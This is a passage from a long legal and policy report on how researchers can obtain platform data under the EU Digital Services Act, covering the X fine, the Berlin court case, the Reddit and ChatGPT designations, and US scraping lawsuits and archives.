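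Some of the problems were easy to fix. The Irish coordinator accepts documents only in English or Irish, and the team had sent its proof of university employment in another language. The security requirements are harder to meet. The team fell short of them even though it had used standards that satisfied research funders and two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application needs a university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. A graduate student working alone would have little chance of getting all of them involved.

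The request for public posts may also have caused difficulty because the delegated act requires the coordinator to consider whether researchers could get the data elsewhere. Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU’s Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, warns that applicants may therefore have to evaluate a platform's API to show that it isn't good enough. Future applicants for TikTok data could cite the gaps that Entrena-Serrano and colleagues found in its API.

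If the Irish coordinator had approved the application, it would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request" specifying the data and how the researchers should receive it. TikTok would then have had 15 days to ask for changes. Article 40(5) allows such a request if the platform does not have the data, or if giving access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, particularly trade secrets. The platform must also propose another way to meet the researchers' needs. The coordinator has 15 days to decide, and mediation can add 40 working days. Van de Kerkhof puts the total at up to 150 working days, or about seven months, before any extensions. A researcher on a short contract could receive the data after their funding had run out.

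The coordinator also decides whether the platform sends the data to the researchers or keeps it in a secure environment. Platforms should not restrict the software researchers use, or make researchers refresh and delete data, unless the coordinator sets those conditions. These rules could remove some of the obstacles in Meta's clean room and TikTok's API. But Goanta and Iamnitchi expect contracts to forbid sharing the data with anyone outside the research team, which would rule out tests of commercial AI models and stop peer reviewers from checking the data.

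### Whether anyone has been approved

Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data, and common topics included illegal content, advertising and AI features. The Commission said coordinators were assessing the applications but did not say how many they had approved or refused.

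In June, the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* mentioned one publicly known refusal, probably the one Goanta and Iamnitchi had described, and noted that the Irish coordinator had not yet used its power to request data from a platform. Other applicants may have kept their refusals private.

Two accounts from September disagree about whether coordinators had approved any applications for non-public data. Bruns, in notes on Katrin Weller's keynote published on 16 September, records that they had approved none. On 4 September, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, wrote that AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit research and campaign group, was already using "its Article 40(4) vetted-researcher access" and was investigating whether Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above search results, were reducing visits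 to news sites.

Weller's account is almost certainly right. Vermeulen and Lemoine link to an October 2025 press release in which AlgorithmWatch announced that it was requesting the data from Google. AlgorithmWatch had only just applied, and the press release does not mention an approval. Coordinators have to publish a summary of every request they send to a platform, so specialists would have been unlikely to miss an approval.

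The newness of the applications does not fully explain the lack of approvals. If the 80 working days began when researchers applied, all 49 applications should have had a decision or a notice of delay by about 10 September. But according to Bruns's notes, coordinators often question applicants over several rounds before considering approval, so some of the delay may come from incomplete applications. The Irish coordinator also has limited staff and is responsible for most of the large platforms.

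The first applicants may have had worse chances than later ones because they applied before the Irish coordinator published its guidance in February 2026. Until an application succeeds, researchers can't know how strongly platforms will resist or whether the data will be usable.

### The fine on X

The Commission has done more to enforce access to public data. On 5 December 2025, it fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. Pingen (2026) reports in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* that X was fined for deceiving users with its paid blue checkmarks, keeping an inadequate advertising archive, and obstructing researchers' access to public data.

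Obstructing researchers accounted for €40 million of X's fine. In *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, Marsh and Seiling (2026) examined a partly redacted copy of the decision, which Republicans on a US congressional committee had published. Both work for organisations that press for better data access, but much of the evidence they describe comes from X's own documents.

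For five months after the duty took effect in 2023, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. It later told the Commission that three employees were working on applications part-time. Researchers sometimes waited more than a month for a reply, although X gave them two weeks to answer its questions. X accepted 4.7% of applications in May 2024, one of the few such figures left unredacted in the published copy.

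That rate alone would not prove a breach, since some applicants may have been ineligible. The stronger evidence is that X rejected people for reasons the law does not allow. It turned away researchers based outside the EU, although the DSA requires only that their work help explain risks in the EU. It also steered rejected applicants to its paid plans. The Commission decided that applicants for public data do not need a university post and that charging them unlawfully restricts their research.

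X had also demanded that projects be "directly and exclusively" about systemic risks in the EU. The Commission reads the law more broadly. A team may collect posts about elections around the world if this helps it understand threats to elections in Europe. Researchers may study both how people use a platform and how the company designed it, and the Commission named psychology among the suitable fields. Research on norms could therefore qualify if the team can connect it to one of the systemic risks.

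The Commission also objected to X's ban on scraping by eligible researchers, but not to the duration of the access X granted.

### X's action plan and appeal

X had to propose remedies, and its first proposals were inadequate. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of the national coordinators, still considered the revised plan insufficient in June 2026, mainly because the proposed audit had weaknesses. The Commission clarified several points and accepted the plan in July, according to its press release *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

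X promised to process applications faster, give eligible researchers free access and stop forbidding them to scrape public data. It has six months to make the changes, until about mid-January 2027, and must then submit an independent audit.

In its plan, X promised researchers "appropriate volumes" of data without saying how much, and Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) criticise the phrase as undefined in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*. They also worry that the auditor will check only whether X has an application form and a fee waiver. They want the auditor to compare the API's results with what users see, the method Bekavac and Mayer used for Instagram and TikTok. This would be a much better test, because a platform can approve every applicant and still supply incomplete data.

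Researchers also have reason to doubt that X will apply its new procedure fairly. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) cites a public tracker where researchers submit their correspondence with platforms. None of the tracked applications to X had led to direct access. People with bad experiences may be more likely to contribute, but the Commission's findings about X's old procedure also support this doubt.

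X.AI Holdings, Elon Musk and two X companies filed three separate cases against the fine in the EU courts on 16 February 2026, listed in heise online's *Elon Musk's X takes action against EU million-euro fine for DSA violations*. The official notice of the X.AI case, EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026), gives eight arguments. Several concern whether X.AI can be liable for X's conduct, and another is that the Commission ignored how new the alleged offence was when it set the fine. If the court accepted only these arguments, researchers would keep the rights that the Commission described.

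X.AI's seventh argument, which matters more to researchers, is that Article 40(12) does not contain the duties about the scope and manner of access that the Commission read into it. If the court agreed, X could have grounds to withdraw some of its new commitments, and other platforms could restrict access too. The appeal was still pending in late July, and the Coalition for Independent Technology Research had asked to take part.

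### Meta, TikTok and AliExpress

In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok were also failing to give researchers adequate access to public data. Before a final ruling, each company can contest the evidence or offer binding commitments to avoid a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

Meta has since settled a different part of its case. On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted Meta's commitments to make it easier for users to report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions. Meta has four months to make these changes, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. These commitments do not appear to cover researchers'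 access.

The latest step against TikTok also concerns an issue other than data access. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported on 6 November that the EU had told the company to change its feed. The Commission does not appear to have made a final decision on researchers' access to either company's data.

The cases against Meta and TikTok may be harder to decide than the one against X, which had gone months without approving anyone for data access. Meta and TikTok both have working research tools, so the Commission has to judge whether those tools are good enough.

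In June 2025, the Commission accepted binding commitments from the online shop AliExpress, including one to give researchers access to public data. This may help researchers who study illegal products, but it offers much less to those studying how users treat one another.

### The Berlin case

The Commission looks for widespread failures and does not rule on individual complaints. A researcher with a deadline may therefore have to go to court. Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a Berlin non-profit that studies public debate and elections, has sued X twice.

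In its first case, DRI sued X on 4 February 2025 with the Society for Civil Rights (GFF), a German litigation group, to obtain data before Germany's election. Less than 72 hours later, the Berlin Regional Court ordered X to provide the data, according to Euronews (2025). But DRI eventually lost because the court decided that DRI had waited too long to sue. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), who work for DRI and GFF, write in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that German courts usually expect people who seek an urgent order to act within one or two months.

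For its next project, on Hungary's 2026 election, DRI set X strict deadlines and sued promptly when X refused. A different judge at the same court ruled that DRI could not sue in Germany. DRI appealed, and on 17 February 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Berlin ordered X to give DRI free API access without quotas until 30 June.

X had argued that only individuals could be researchers and that DRI was "an activist organization with political objectives". The appeal court rejected both arguments. It also accepted DRI's data protection measures and its request for posts from 1 January to 30 June.

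The court's reasoning could help other researchers. The court treated access to public data as a right that researchers can enforce themselves. It also treated X's refusal as a tort (a civil wrong), which allowed DRI to sue where it was based instead of in Ireland, where litigation is too expensive for most research projects.

Hausfeld, the law firm that represented DRI, says in *Data access under the DSA* that the judgment is final. But other courts in Germany and elsewhere in the EU can still decide differently. According to Peers's legal guide *Digital Services Act* (2026, updated in October), the case law has not settled whether individuals can enforce the DSA in court.

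Research on norms would probably benefit less than research on elections. DRI could get an urgent order because voting day was approaching. A team studying how people rebuke one another could rarely show that its work was urgent, so it might have to bring an ordinary lawsuit and wait much longer.

### Privacy, trade secrets and security

The platforms' claim that their data are too sensitive to share with researchers is weak for public posts, because the platforms also sell access to them. Bekavac and Palmieri point out that X offered equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

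The claim is stronger for non-public data, because platforms do not sell everything they hold. A person's viewing history, for example, could reveal an illness or a sexual orientation they have never mentioned in a post. Researchers can reduce the risk by removing names and working in a secure environment, but detailed histories may still identify people.

Van de Kerkhof, who supports better access, is also concerned that researchers at universities anywhere in the world can apply for non-public data, including in countries with weak privacy laws or governments that interfere in universities. A draft of the delegated act required coordinators to consult data protection authorities, but the final version makes this optional. The earlier rule might have caused long delays, since those authorities are also overworked. A sensible compromise would be to require consultation only when an applicant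 wants to move sensitive data outside the EU.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* on 17 September 2026. The GDPR is the EU's main data protection law. The guidelines cover subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and the protection of children, but have no section on researcher access under Article 40. The Board tells regulators to consult one another when their responsibilities overlap. Researchers still have to work out for themselves how to satisfy both laws. The Irish coordinator advises them to involve their university's data protection officer before applying.

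Trade secrets are a weaker reason for refusal. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, a commercial concern should not automatically block access, though it may justify stricter conditions. AlgorithmWatch's application could test this if a coordinator approves it. Google may consider the number of people who read an AI Overview without visiting another site to be commercially sensitive. AlgorithmWatch could still analyse those figures in a secure environment and publish only the overall share.

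Security objections can be more serious. If a platform disclosed exactly how it detects fake accounts, the people who run them could learn to avoid detection. That risk would justify withholding some technical details, but not the number of fake accounts the platform removed.

A platform's claim that the data do not exist may be the hardest to challenge. The coordinator can examine the claim, but van de Kerkhof doubts that either the coordinator or the researcher will have much opportunity to verify it. Researchers rarely know what data a platform records, and the platform does not have to list all of it.

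### What counts as data

Platforms are supposed to publish catalogues of the data that researchers can request, though researchers may also ask for unlisted data. Van de Kerkhof writes that without a catalogue, researchers have to guess what data a platform has. Weller found the catalogues underdeveloped and superficial.

Neither the DSA nor the delegated act defines "data". Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, examined the platforms' catalogues and ten submissions they made while the Commission was drafting the delegated act. Booking.com and Amazon wanted "data" to mean only raw numerical datasets, while X objected to giving access to raw data. Meta argued that platforms should not have to create new data for researchers and questioned whether researchers had the skills to use what they received.

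Meta's objection to creating data is reasonable up to a point. A researcher should not be able to make a platform build a new system for tracking its users, which could also harm their privacy. But platforms should not use this argument to avoid simple work, such as combining two existing tables. Cases will be harder to decide when a platform has the information but has never put it into a form that a researcher could use.

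The narrow definition favoured by Booking.com and Amazon would particularly hinder research on norms. A dataset might show that moderators removed 10,000 comments for harassment, but a researcher would also need the comments and the moderators' instructions to understand what they meant by harassment. The delegated act's introductory text supports a wider definition, because its examples include records of changes to moderation, internal documents and the results of experiments on users.

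The catalogues vary in how closely they follow this wider definition. Meta and Google mostly refer researchers to existing tools and datasets, while TikTok emphasises numerical measures. Annabell found the widest range of material at Zalando, an online fashion shop whose catalogue includes experiments and moderation documents. That catalogue is a good model for other companies, though Zalando's own data is probably of little use for studying how people argue.

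The definition of "publicly accessible" is also disputed. Bekavac and Palmieri want it to cover everything a platform recommends to users, along with the information it sends to their devices. They note that Meta has changed its definition three times since launching its research tool. Their proposal would stop platforms from withholding a post from researchers as private after showing it to millions of people.

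Someone with 50 followers may not expect a post to enter a research dataset just because an algorithm promoted it. Bekavac and Palmieri would include the post but put safeguards on access. That seems right if the post reached a million people, but less clearly so if it reached 200. A minimum number of views might protect people whose posts reached few readers better than a minimum number of followers would, and it would still let researchers study posts that spread widely from small accounts.

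## What EU law may open at Reddit and ChatGPT from January 2027

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated Reddit as a very large platform and ChatGPT as a very large search engine, so researchers will be able to request data from both under Article 40. The companies have four months from notification to comply. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as January 2027, but some press reports, including Stanciuc's (2026) *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*, put it at the end of November.

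Reddit declared 57.2 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Neither company appears to have challenged its designation in court. OpenAI would find the search engine label awkward to dispute because, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note, its own transparency reports have treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines since 2024.

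### Reddit's new duty and its closing API

Reddit's duty to researchers will begin at about the time it starts cutting off unregistered API users, and roughly two months before it closes the public API in March. The DSA does not oblige Reddit to keep that API open, so Reddit could give eligible researchers a separate channel, perhaps by expanding Reddit for Researchers. But it probably can't offer them only a paid licence, because the Commission treated X's charges as an unlawful restriction.

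X's record suggests that the new channel could open late. X approved no researchers in its first five months under the duty, although it received 143 applications in November and December 2023 alone, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). A similar delay at Reddit would leave a permanent gap in any study of removed comments.

It is also unclear whether Reddit may keep public posts inside a secure environment. Democracy Reporting International (2025) argues that researchers should be able to export public data to their own systems, because applicants already have to show that they can protect it. It also notes that Google's researcher programme allows scraping of YouTube. The argument is strong for posts that anyone can read, but no authority has ruled on it for Reddit.

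Reddit may also need better search tools. NetLab UFRJ found that Reddit's API could not filter posts by language or location, which a team studying risks in the EU would often need to do.

Reddit could eventually leave the strictest tier. If its EU audience shrank by about 21%, it would fall below the threshold of 45 million users, and the Commission could then end its designation, as it did for the adult site Stripchat in 2025. Reddit's plan to require logins might cause such a drop, since most of its daily visitors worldwide are logged out.

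### What researchers could claim from Reddit

The DSA does not define "publicly accessible", so the table below is analysis and not settled law.

| Data | Likely route | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Posts, comments, scores and rules in open subreddits | Public data | Whether researchers may export them |
| The same material behind a login | Probably public data | Whether anyone can still sign up automatically |
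| Posts in private subreddits | Probably non-public data | How much privacy members expected |
| Comments that moderators removed | Non-public data | How long Reddit keeps the text |
| Records of who removed what, and why | Non-public data | Moderators' privacy |
| Bot detection records | Non-public data | Whether disclosure would help people evade detection |

A login requirement alone should not make posts private. *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025), by the legal scholar Daphne Keller, considers the similar case of X, which briefly hid all posts from logged-out visitors in 2023. Under the DSA's introductory text, information counts as available to the public if a site admits users without a human deciding whom to let in. On that reasoning, a post on r/AmItheAsshole would stay public as long as anyone could create an account and read it. A post in a private subreddit whose moderators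 choose its members would not count as public.

But the introductory text explains a different phrase, "dissemination to the public", and Keller doubts that lawmakers meant it to settle researchers' rights. She would ask instead what users expected when they posted. That test also favours access to Reddit's older posts, because users knew when they wrote them that anyone could read them without an account. People who join after the change might reasonably expect a smaller audience, though they could hardly expect privacy.

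Removed comments are harder to claim. Keller argues that a post can count as publicly accessible because it was once public, which would let researchers keep a copy they made before a moderator removed it. Whether they could make Reddit supply a comment that no longer appears on the site is less clear. However, Article 40(12) includes real-time data "where technically possible", and with a live feed researchers could copy comments before moderators removed them, as Chandrasekharan and colleagues did in 2016.

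A live feed would still not show who removed a comment or why. Reddit has such records, since moderators can see them for their own subreddits, and a vetted researcher could request them with codes in place of moderators' names. The researcher could then check whether the same moderator treated similar comments differently. A team studying bots could ask Reddit how many suspected bot accounts it had found on r/ChangeMyView, and when, without asking how it found them.

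These requests would go to the Dutch coordinator. The European Commission's documents initially conflicted on who supervised Reddit, but its corrected press release names the Netherlands. This may help applicants, because the Netherlands was responsible for four of the 25 designated services in July 2026 and Ireland for 16, according to a Commission list. But a smaller caseload doesn't guarantee success. In Germany, applicants had withdrawn six of the eight requests the coordinator received by the end of 2025, PPC Land reports.

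### Why ordinary chats remain unsettled

The DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results in any format. Marco Bassini, a legal scholar at Tilburg University, explains in *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* (Il Sole 24 Ore) that the result could be a summary instead of a list of links. ChatGPT fits this definition when it searches the web, but it is not obviously searching anything when it answers from its training alone.

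According to Politico's reporting, cited in The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, the DSA's strictest duties should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election. Those duties may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA in the European Parliament, has warned that they might also not cover emotional dependency and manipulative design.

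The DSA may cover ordinary chats because it requires companies to assess risks from their service and its "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as a related system. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and says it can investigate related systems where applicable. People also move between search and conversation in the same window, so a rule that covered only search would be difficult to apply.

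A narrower reading has a precedent, because the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging. ChatGPT's figure of 159.1 million users likewise covers only its search feature. The law may fit chatbots badly. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) points out that the DSA does not place even search engines in any of its three categories of intermediary service.

The Commission's full decision might answer the question, but it was not public when the designation was announced. Publication can take years. In July 2026, the Commission still listed three designation decisions from December 2023 as unavailable.

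### What researchers could request from OpenAI

ChatGPT has no public archive like Reddit's. A researcher can read the answers to their own questions, but other people's conversations are private and would be among the most sensitive data anyone could request. The right to public data may therefore amount to a right to ask ChatGPT many questions and record the answers and their sources. That would still let a team ask the same 500 questions about an election every day for a month and count which news sites ChatGPT cited. No one has yet tested whether OpenAI would have to provide free automated access for this.

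Vetted researchers could ask for more through the Irish coordinator, which is responsible for ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the way ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources fits the DSA's concern with algorithmic amplification. A request might cover:

- the pages ChatGPT retrieved for a sample of searches, including those it did not cite
- the share of users who clicked through to a source, much like the figures AlgorithmWatch has requested from Google
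- the results of internal tests comparing different ways of ranking sources or wording answers

Requests about ChatGPT's answers are more doubtful if they concern chats without a search. But Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says research may concern risks from how a service is used as well as how it is designed. A team studying how people rely on ChatGPT's health answers could start by asking for aggregate figures on answers that involved a search.

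Researchers might also ask OpenAI whether a particular set of Reddit threads was in its training data. The answer would address contamination more directly than any test they can run from outside the company. OpenAI could object that its training data are a trade secret, though disclosing what share of 1,000 named threads it had trained on would reveal little about the rest. Researchers would find it harder to show that the answer helps explain a systemic risk.

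### Whether building an AI test is a permitted purpose

The best guidance comes from the decision against X. By 8 May 2024, X had rejected 243 applications, 123 of them because the data did not appear to be "solely" for research on systemic risks in the EU. The European Commission considered X's reading too strict. It instead required that researchers use the data only for research and that the research contribute to understanding those risks. Training a commercial AI, for example, would not count as research under the Commission's reading.

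Testing a commercial AI is different from training one, so the decision does not rule out AI tests in general. But a team could break the first condition if it sent Reddit posts to a company that then trained on them. To avoid this, the team would need the company to agree not to keep the posts, or would need to run a model itself.

No authority has ruled on the second condition for an AI test, so the following judgements about three possible projects are inferences from the X decision.

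A study of community rules on AI fits the DSA most easily. A team could, for example, compare the rules of 5,000 subreddits and ask whether bans on AI-written text reduce false health claims or coordinated manipulation, both of which are among the risks the DSA covers. It should not matter that volunteers write most of the rules, because the Commission accepts that risks can come from how people use a service. The team could probably include art communities for comparison, but a study of art communities alone would have a weaker claim to the data.

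EU law arguably entitles researchers to new Reddit posts for a test of chatbot sycophancy, but this is doubtful. They would collect disputes in which r/AmItheAsshole blamed the poster and measure how often chatbots took the poster's side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that one sycophantic conversation made people less willing to repair a relationship, which gives the researchers a plausible link to mental well-being. But the posts come from Reddit, while the harm comes from chatbots, some of which the European Commission has not designated. In the X decision, the Commission called cross-platform studies extremely valuable, but the study it was defending tracked disinformation on X as well as elsewhere. The Commission did not decide whether researchers can use one service's data to study a risk that arises only on another.

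The team would have a better case if it tested Reddit Answers, because Reddit runs both the AI tool and the site that supplies the posts. ChatGPT with search on would be the next best choice. Testing only a model from a company outside the DSA's strictest tier would be the hardest to justify.

A general test of moral judgement fits worst, because knowing whether a model's verdict matches Reddit's on a guest who left a wedding early does not obviously help anyone understand a systemic risk. The team might qualify if it instead tested, for example, whether ChatGPT judges the same behaviour more harshly when the author is a woman, since discrimination is a matter of fundamental rights. But it would then have to carry out that study, and not use it as a pretext for collecting a general test set.

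### Whether researchers could publish the test

Access to posts does not include a right to republish them. X's terms, as quoted by the European Commission, forbid DSA researchers to share retrieved data, or anything derived from it, outside their organisation, with narrow exceptions. Marsh and Seiling list four failures in their account of the decision, and this ban is not among them. Reddit already has a similar rule for academic users and will probably keep it. Copyright is another obstacle, because users own most of what they write. EU law lets non-commercial researchers analyse such text with software, but this does not include a right to publish it.

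The European Commission also indicated that researchers need not publish anything to get access to public data. This suits a held-out test, because a team could publish its scores and methods but keep the posts private.

Publishing only the posts' identifiers would let other eligible researchers request the same posts from Reddit. This may be the main way to rebuild a dataset after March 2027. But Google and OpenAI could also use the identifiers to find the posts through their licences, so a team that wants to compare companies' models should withhold even the identifiers until it has stopped using the test.

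Marsh and Seiling raise the broader question of whether a project's outputs must also serve only research on systemic risks. If so, publishing an AI test could be a problem, because developers would use it to improve their products. That reading seems too strict, since companies can make commercial use of almost any published finding.

The study of community rules would be the easiest to share, because a table showing which subreddits ban AI-written text, require disclosure or have no rule would contain no personal stories. Other researchers could check the table against the rules that Lloyd and colleagues published.

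## Collecting data without the platform's permission

A team that doesn't qualify under the DSA, or can't wait for a decision, can still get data without the platform's approval. It can scrape a site's pages, download an archive that someone else made, ask users for copies of their own data or study a network that publishes everything. Scraping in particular carries legal risks that US courts have not yet settled.

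### What the scraping suits have settled so far

A scraper collects what a visitor to the site would see. On r/AmItheAsshole, that means the story, the scores and whichever comments the page loads. It misses comments that moderators removed before the scrape. A site may also block the scraper partway through a thread if its traffic looks automated, which leaves gaps that are hard to measure afterwards.

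Platforms have mostly sued scrapers for breaking their terms of service or getting around technical barriers. Copyright claims are difficult for platforms to bring because users own the copyright in most posts. But US federal copyright law also overrides state-law claims that are in substance copyright claims, so much of the argument in these cases is about whether the platform's complaint goes beyond copying.

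| Case | Latest known stage | What it suggests for a university |
|---|---|---|
| Meta v. Bright Data | Meta lost on logged-out scraping in January 2024, then dropped the case | Some platforms' terms don't cover visitors without an account |
| X v. Bright Data | Settlement in principle, June 2025 | Burdening a platform's servers makes a suit more likely to succeed |
| Reddit v. Anthropic | Hearing in August 2026 on Anthropic's request to dismiss | A research purpose may be no defence to a contract claim |
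| Reddit v. SerpApi, Perplexity and others | Main claims survived in July 2026, and SerpApi countersued in August | Evading a bot check may be unlawful even if anyone can read the text |

### Contract claims

Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data, won early rulings against Meta and X. According to Proskauer, the law firm that represented Bright Data, a federal judge decided that Meta's terms do not prohibit scraping public data from Facebook and Instagram while logged out. That decision depended on the wording of Meta's terms, so another platform could write broader ones.

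Judge William Alsup dismissed X's suit in May 2024 because X was using contract law to control posts it did not own, which he thought would "entrench its own private copyright system". Better wording would not fix this problem. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling* explains that he also drew on an earlier appeal ruling about LinkedIn, in which the court warned of "information monopolies". But The Hindu reported that X had not alleged that Bright Data used an account or harmed X's servers. The court let X revive part of the suit once it alleged that Bright Data's methods had caused harm (Clough, 2024, *X Partially Revives Lawsuit Against Israeli Data Scraping Firm*). The settlement seems to have ended the case before an appeal court could review Alsup's reasoning, so other judges are free to disagree with it.

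Reddit's suit against Anthropic is a more serious warning for researchers. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's bots scraped its posts to train the chatbot Claude, broke its user agreement, burdened its systems and interfered with its privacy promises to users. Anthropic argued that this was a copyright dispute and moved the case to federal court. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson sent the case back to California state court because Reddit was complaining about how Anthropic got the posts as well as the copying.

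Thompson also wrote that the user agreement binds Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that this statement rests on Reddit's allegations and that the order decides only where the case is heard. Anthropic repeated its copyright argument before a state judge on 12 August. Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, reports that the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but did not indicate how he would rule. No ruling appears to have followed.

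If Reddit wins its case against Anthropic, a university sued on the same contract grounds could be unable to rely on its best defence, fair use. US copyright law allows some unlicensed copying as fair use, and non-commercial research is one of the stronger cases for it, but fair use doesn't excuse a breach of contract. It would still matter to a judge that a university, unlike Anthropic, sells no product and can collect data slowly. A university could also delete whatever users delete, which would considerably weaken the privacy argument against it.

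European universities have a stronger legal position, because a contract can't override their right under EU copyright law to analyse text they can lawfully read. Data protection law still applies to public posts, so researchers have to justify collecting them and keep them secure.

### Bot checks and copyright law

Reddit's New York case concerns excerpts of Reddit posts that appear on Google's search results pages. Reddit alleges that the AI search company Perplexity got these excerpts using a tool, sold by SerpApi, that collects Google's results automatically. Google tries to stop such tools with SearchGuard, a system that tests whether a visitor is human. Reddit relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted work.

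SerpApi and Perplexity replied that SearchGuard doesn't control access to text that any human visitor can read. Judge Paul Engelmayer disagreed in July 2026 and compared the system to a door that recognises residents' faces and stays shut for other people. His ruling, described in Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), let Reddit's main claims continue. He decided only whether Reddit's allegations, if true, would support those claims.

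The comparison isn't entirely convincing, because a stranger at that door can't get in at all, while someone who runs a scraper can open Google and read the same excerpts. The ruling in effect protects a site's choice about how people read a page. Researchers usually need the automated collection that the site excludes, since they can't copy 50,000 threads by hand.

Buying the data from a scraping company may not remove the risk. Engelmayer found it plausible that Perplexity had itself bypassed SearchGuard, because Perplexity set the parameters and ran the searches. A laboratory that types its own queries into a scraping company's tool would be doing much the same. The DMCA allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so if a court counted each of 5,000 searches as a separate act, the minimum would be $1 million. A non-profit educational institution is exempt from these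 damages if it had no reason to believe it was breaking the rules, but this is harder to claim now that a judge has accepted Reddit's theory.

Other courts may not accept it. The same month, a California judge dismissed similar claims by Google against SerpApi because Google had not plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the copyright owners' authority. Google refiled in August with details of its licences (Southern, 2026, *Google Amends SerpApi Suit With Content Licensing Terms*). Judges also disagree about state law. Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment as copyright claims in substance, whereas Thompson decided that the equivalent claims against Anthropic went beyond copyright. A university's lawyers therefore can't confidently predict how a court would treat unauthorised data collection, because the outcome depends so much on where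 Reddit sues.

### The antitrust counterclaims

On 28 August 2026 SerpApi countersued Reddit for monopolisation and asked for triple damages and a court order. It mainly alleges that Reddit has two versions of its robots.txt file, and that since 1 July 2024 Google's version has allowed crawling while everyone else's has forbidden it. Bing, DuckDuckGo and two smaller search engines lost access to new Reddit posts that day. A consultancy checked the claim three days later with one of Google's testing tools, which fetched the file as Google's crawler receives it.

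SerpApi also argues that Reddit gave its copyright explanation only after it had started blocking other crawlers. Google did not introduce its SearchGuard protection until January 2025, six months after the blocking began. *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal* (Rijo, 2026) adds that Reddit had promised to keep letting in the Internet Archive but later blocked it.

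This is good evidence that Reddit's motive was at least partly commercial, but it may not be enough to support an antitrust claim. US antitrust law rarely forces a company to deal with its rivals, and Reddit can argue that it wanted to control how buyers used the posts. Still, Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025) reported that Bright Data's comparable claims against X largely survived a motion to dismiss. The Reddit case is at an early stage. Law360's *Proskauer Won't Rep Perplexity In Reddit Data-Scraping Suit* reported that in November Perplexity gave up trying to hire Proskauer, Bright Data's former law firm, after Reddit objected that the firm had once worked for Reddit.

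A win for SerpApi would help academics only indirectly, for example if a court made Reddit treat all crawlers alike. Reddit could comply by blocking Google too, though it would lose a lot of search traffic.

Mike Masnick, a long-standing critic of such suits, argues that companies restrict access so they can charge AI firms, and "the rest of us get locked out along the way" (Masnick, 2026, *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*). That fits what has happened to researchers. Scraping is safest when it is slow, logged out and limited to pages with no bot check. Researchers will be able to do this less often as Reddit moves its pages behind a login, and those with accounts can't argue that the user agreement doesn't apply to them.

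Appeal judges have sounded sceptical of X's suit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, so a non-profit that scrapes may face less legal risk than an AI company. Researchers also have more help than they did in 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute offers them legal advice and helps run a defence fund, according to *The Future of Platform Research Depends on Collective Action* (Samuel, 2025). A university's lawyers may still refuse to approve scraping, since even a suit that fails is expensive to defend against.

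### Surviving Reddit archives

Researchers who download an archive of Reddit posts never visit the site, so they have no bot check to evade and no user agreement to accept. Copies of the Pushshift files circulate on Academic Torrents, where people share pieces of files directly with one another, and Reddit would find it difficult to remove them all. Some legal risk remains, because whoever collected the posts may have broken Reddit's terms and users still own what they wrote. A university's ethics board may also ask about posts that users have since deleted.

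The main technical weakness of an archive is that it may copy a comment seconds after someone posts it, when it has almost no votes. Because votes decide the official verdict in r/AmItheAsshole disputes, a researcher using early copies could get a large share of verdicts wrong. Checking each item again a day or two later fixes this but requires continued access. Before using an archive to determine verdicts, a team should compare its scores with those of a few hundred threads that are still online.

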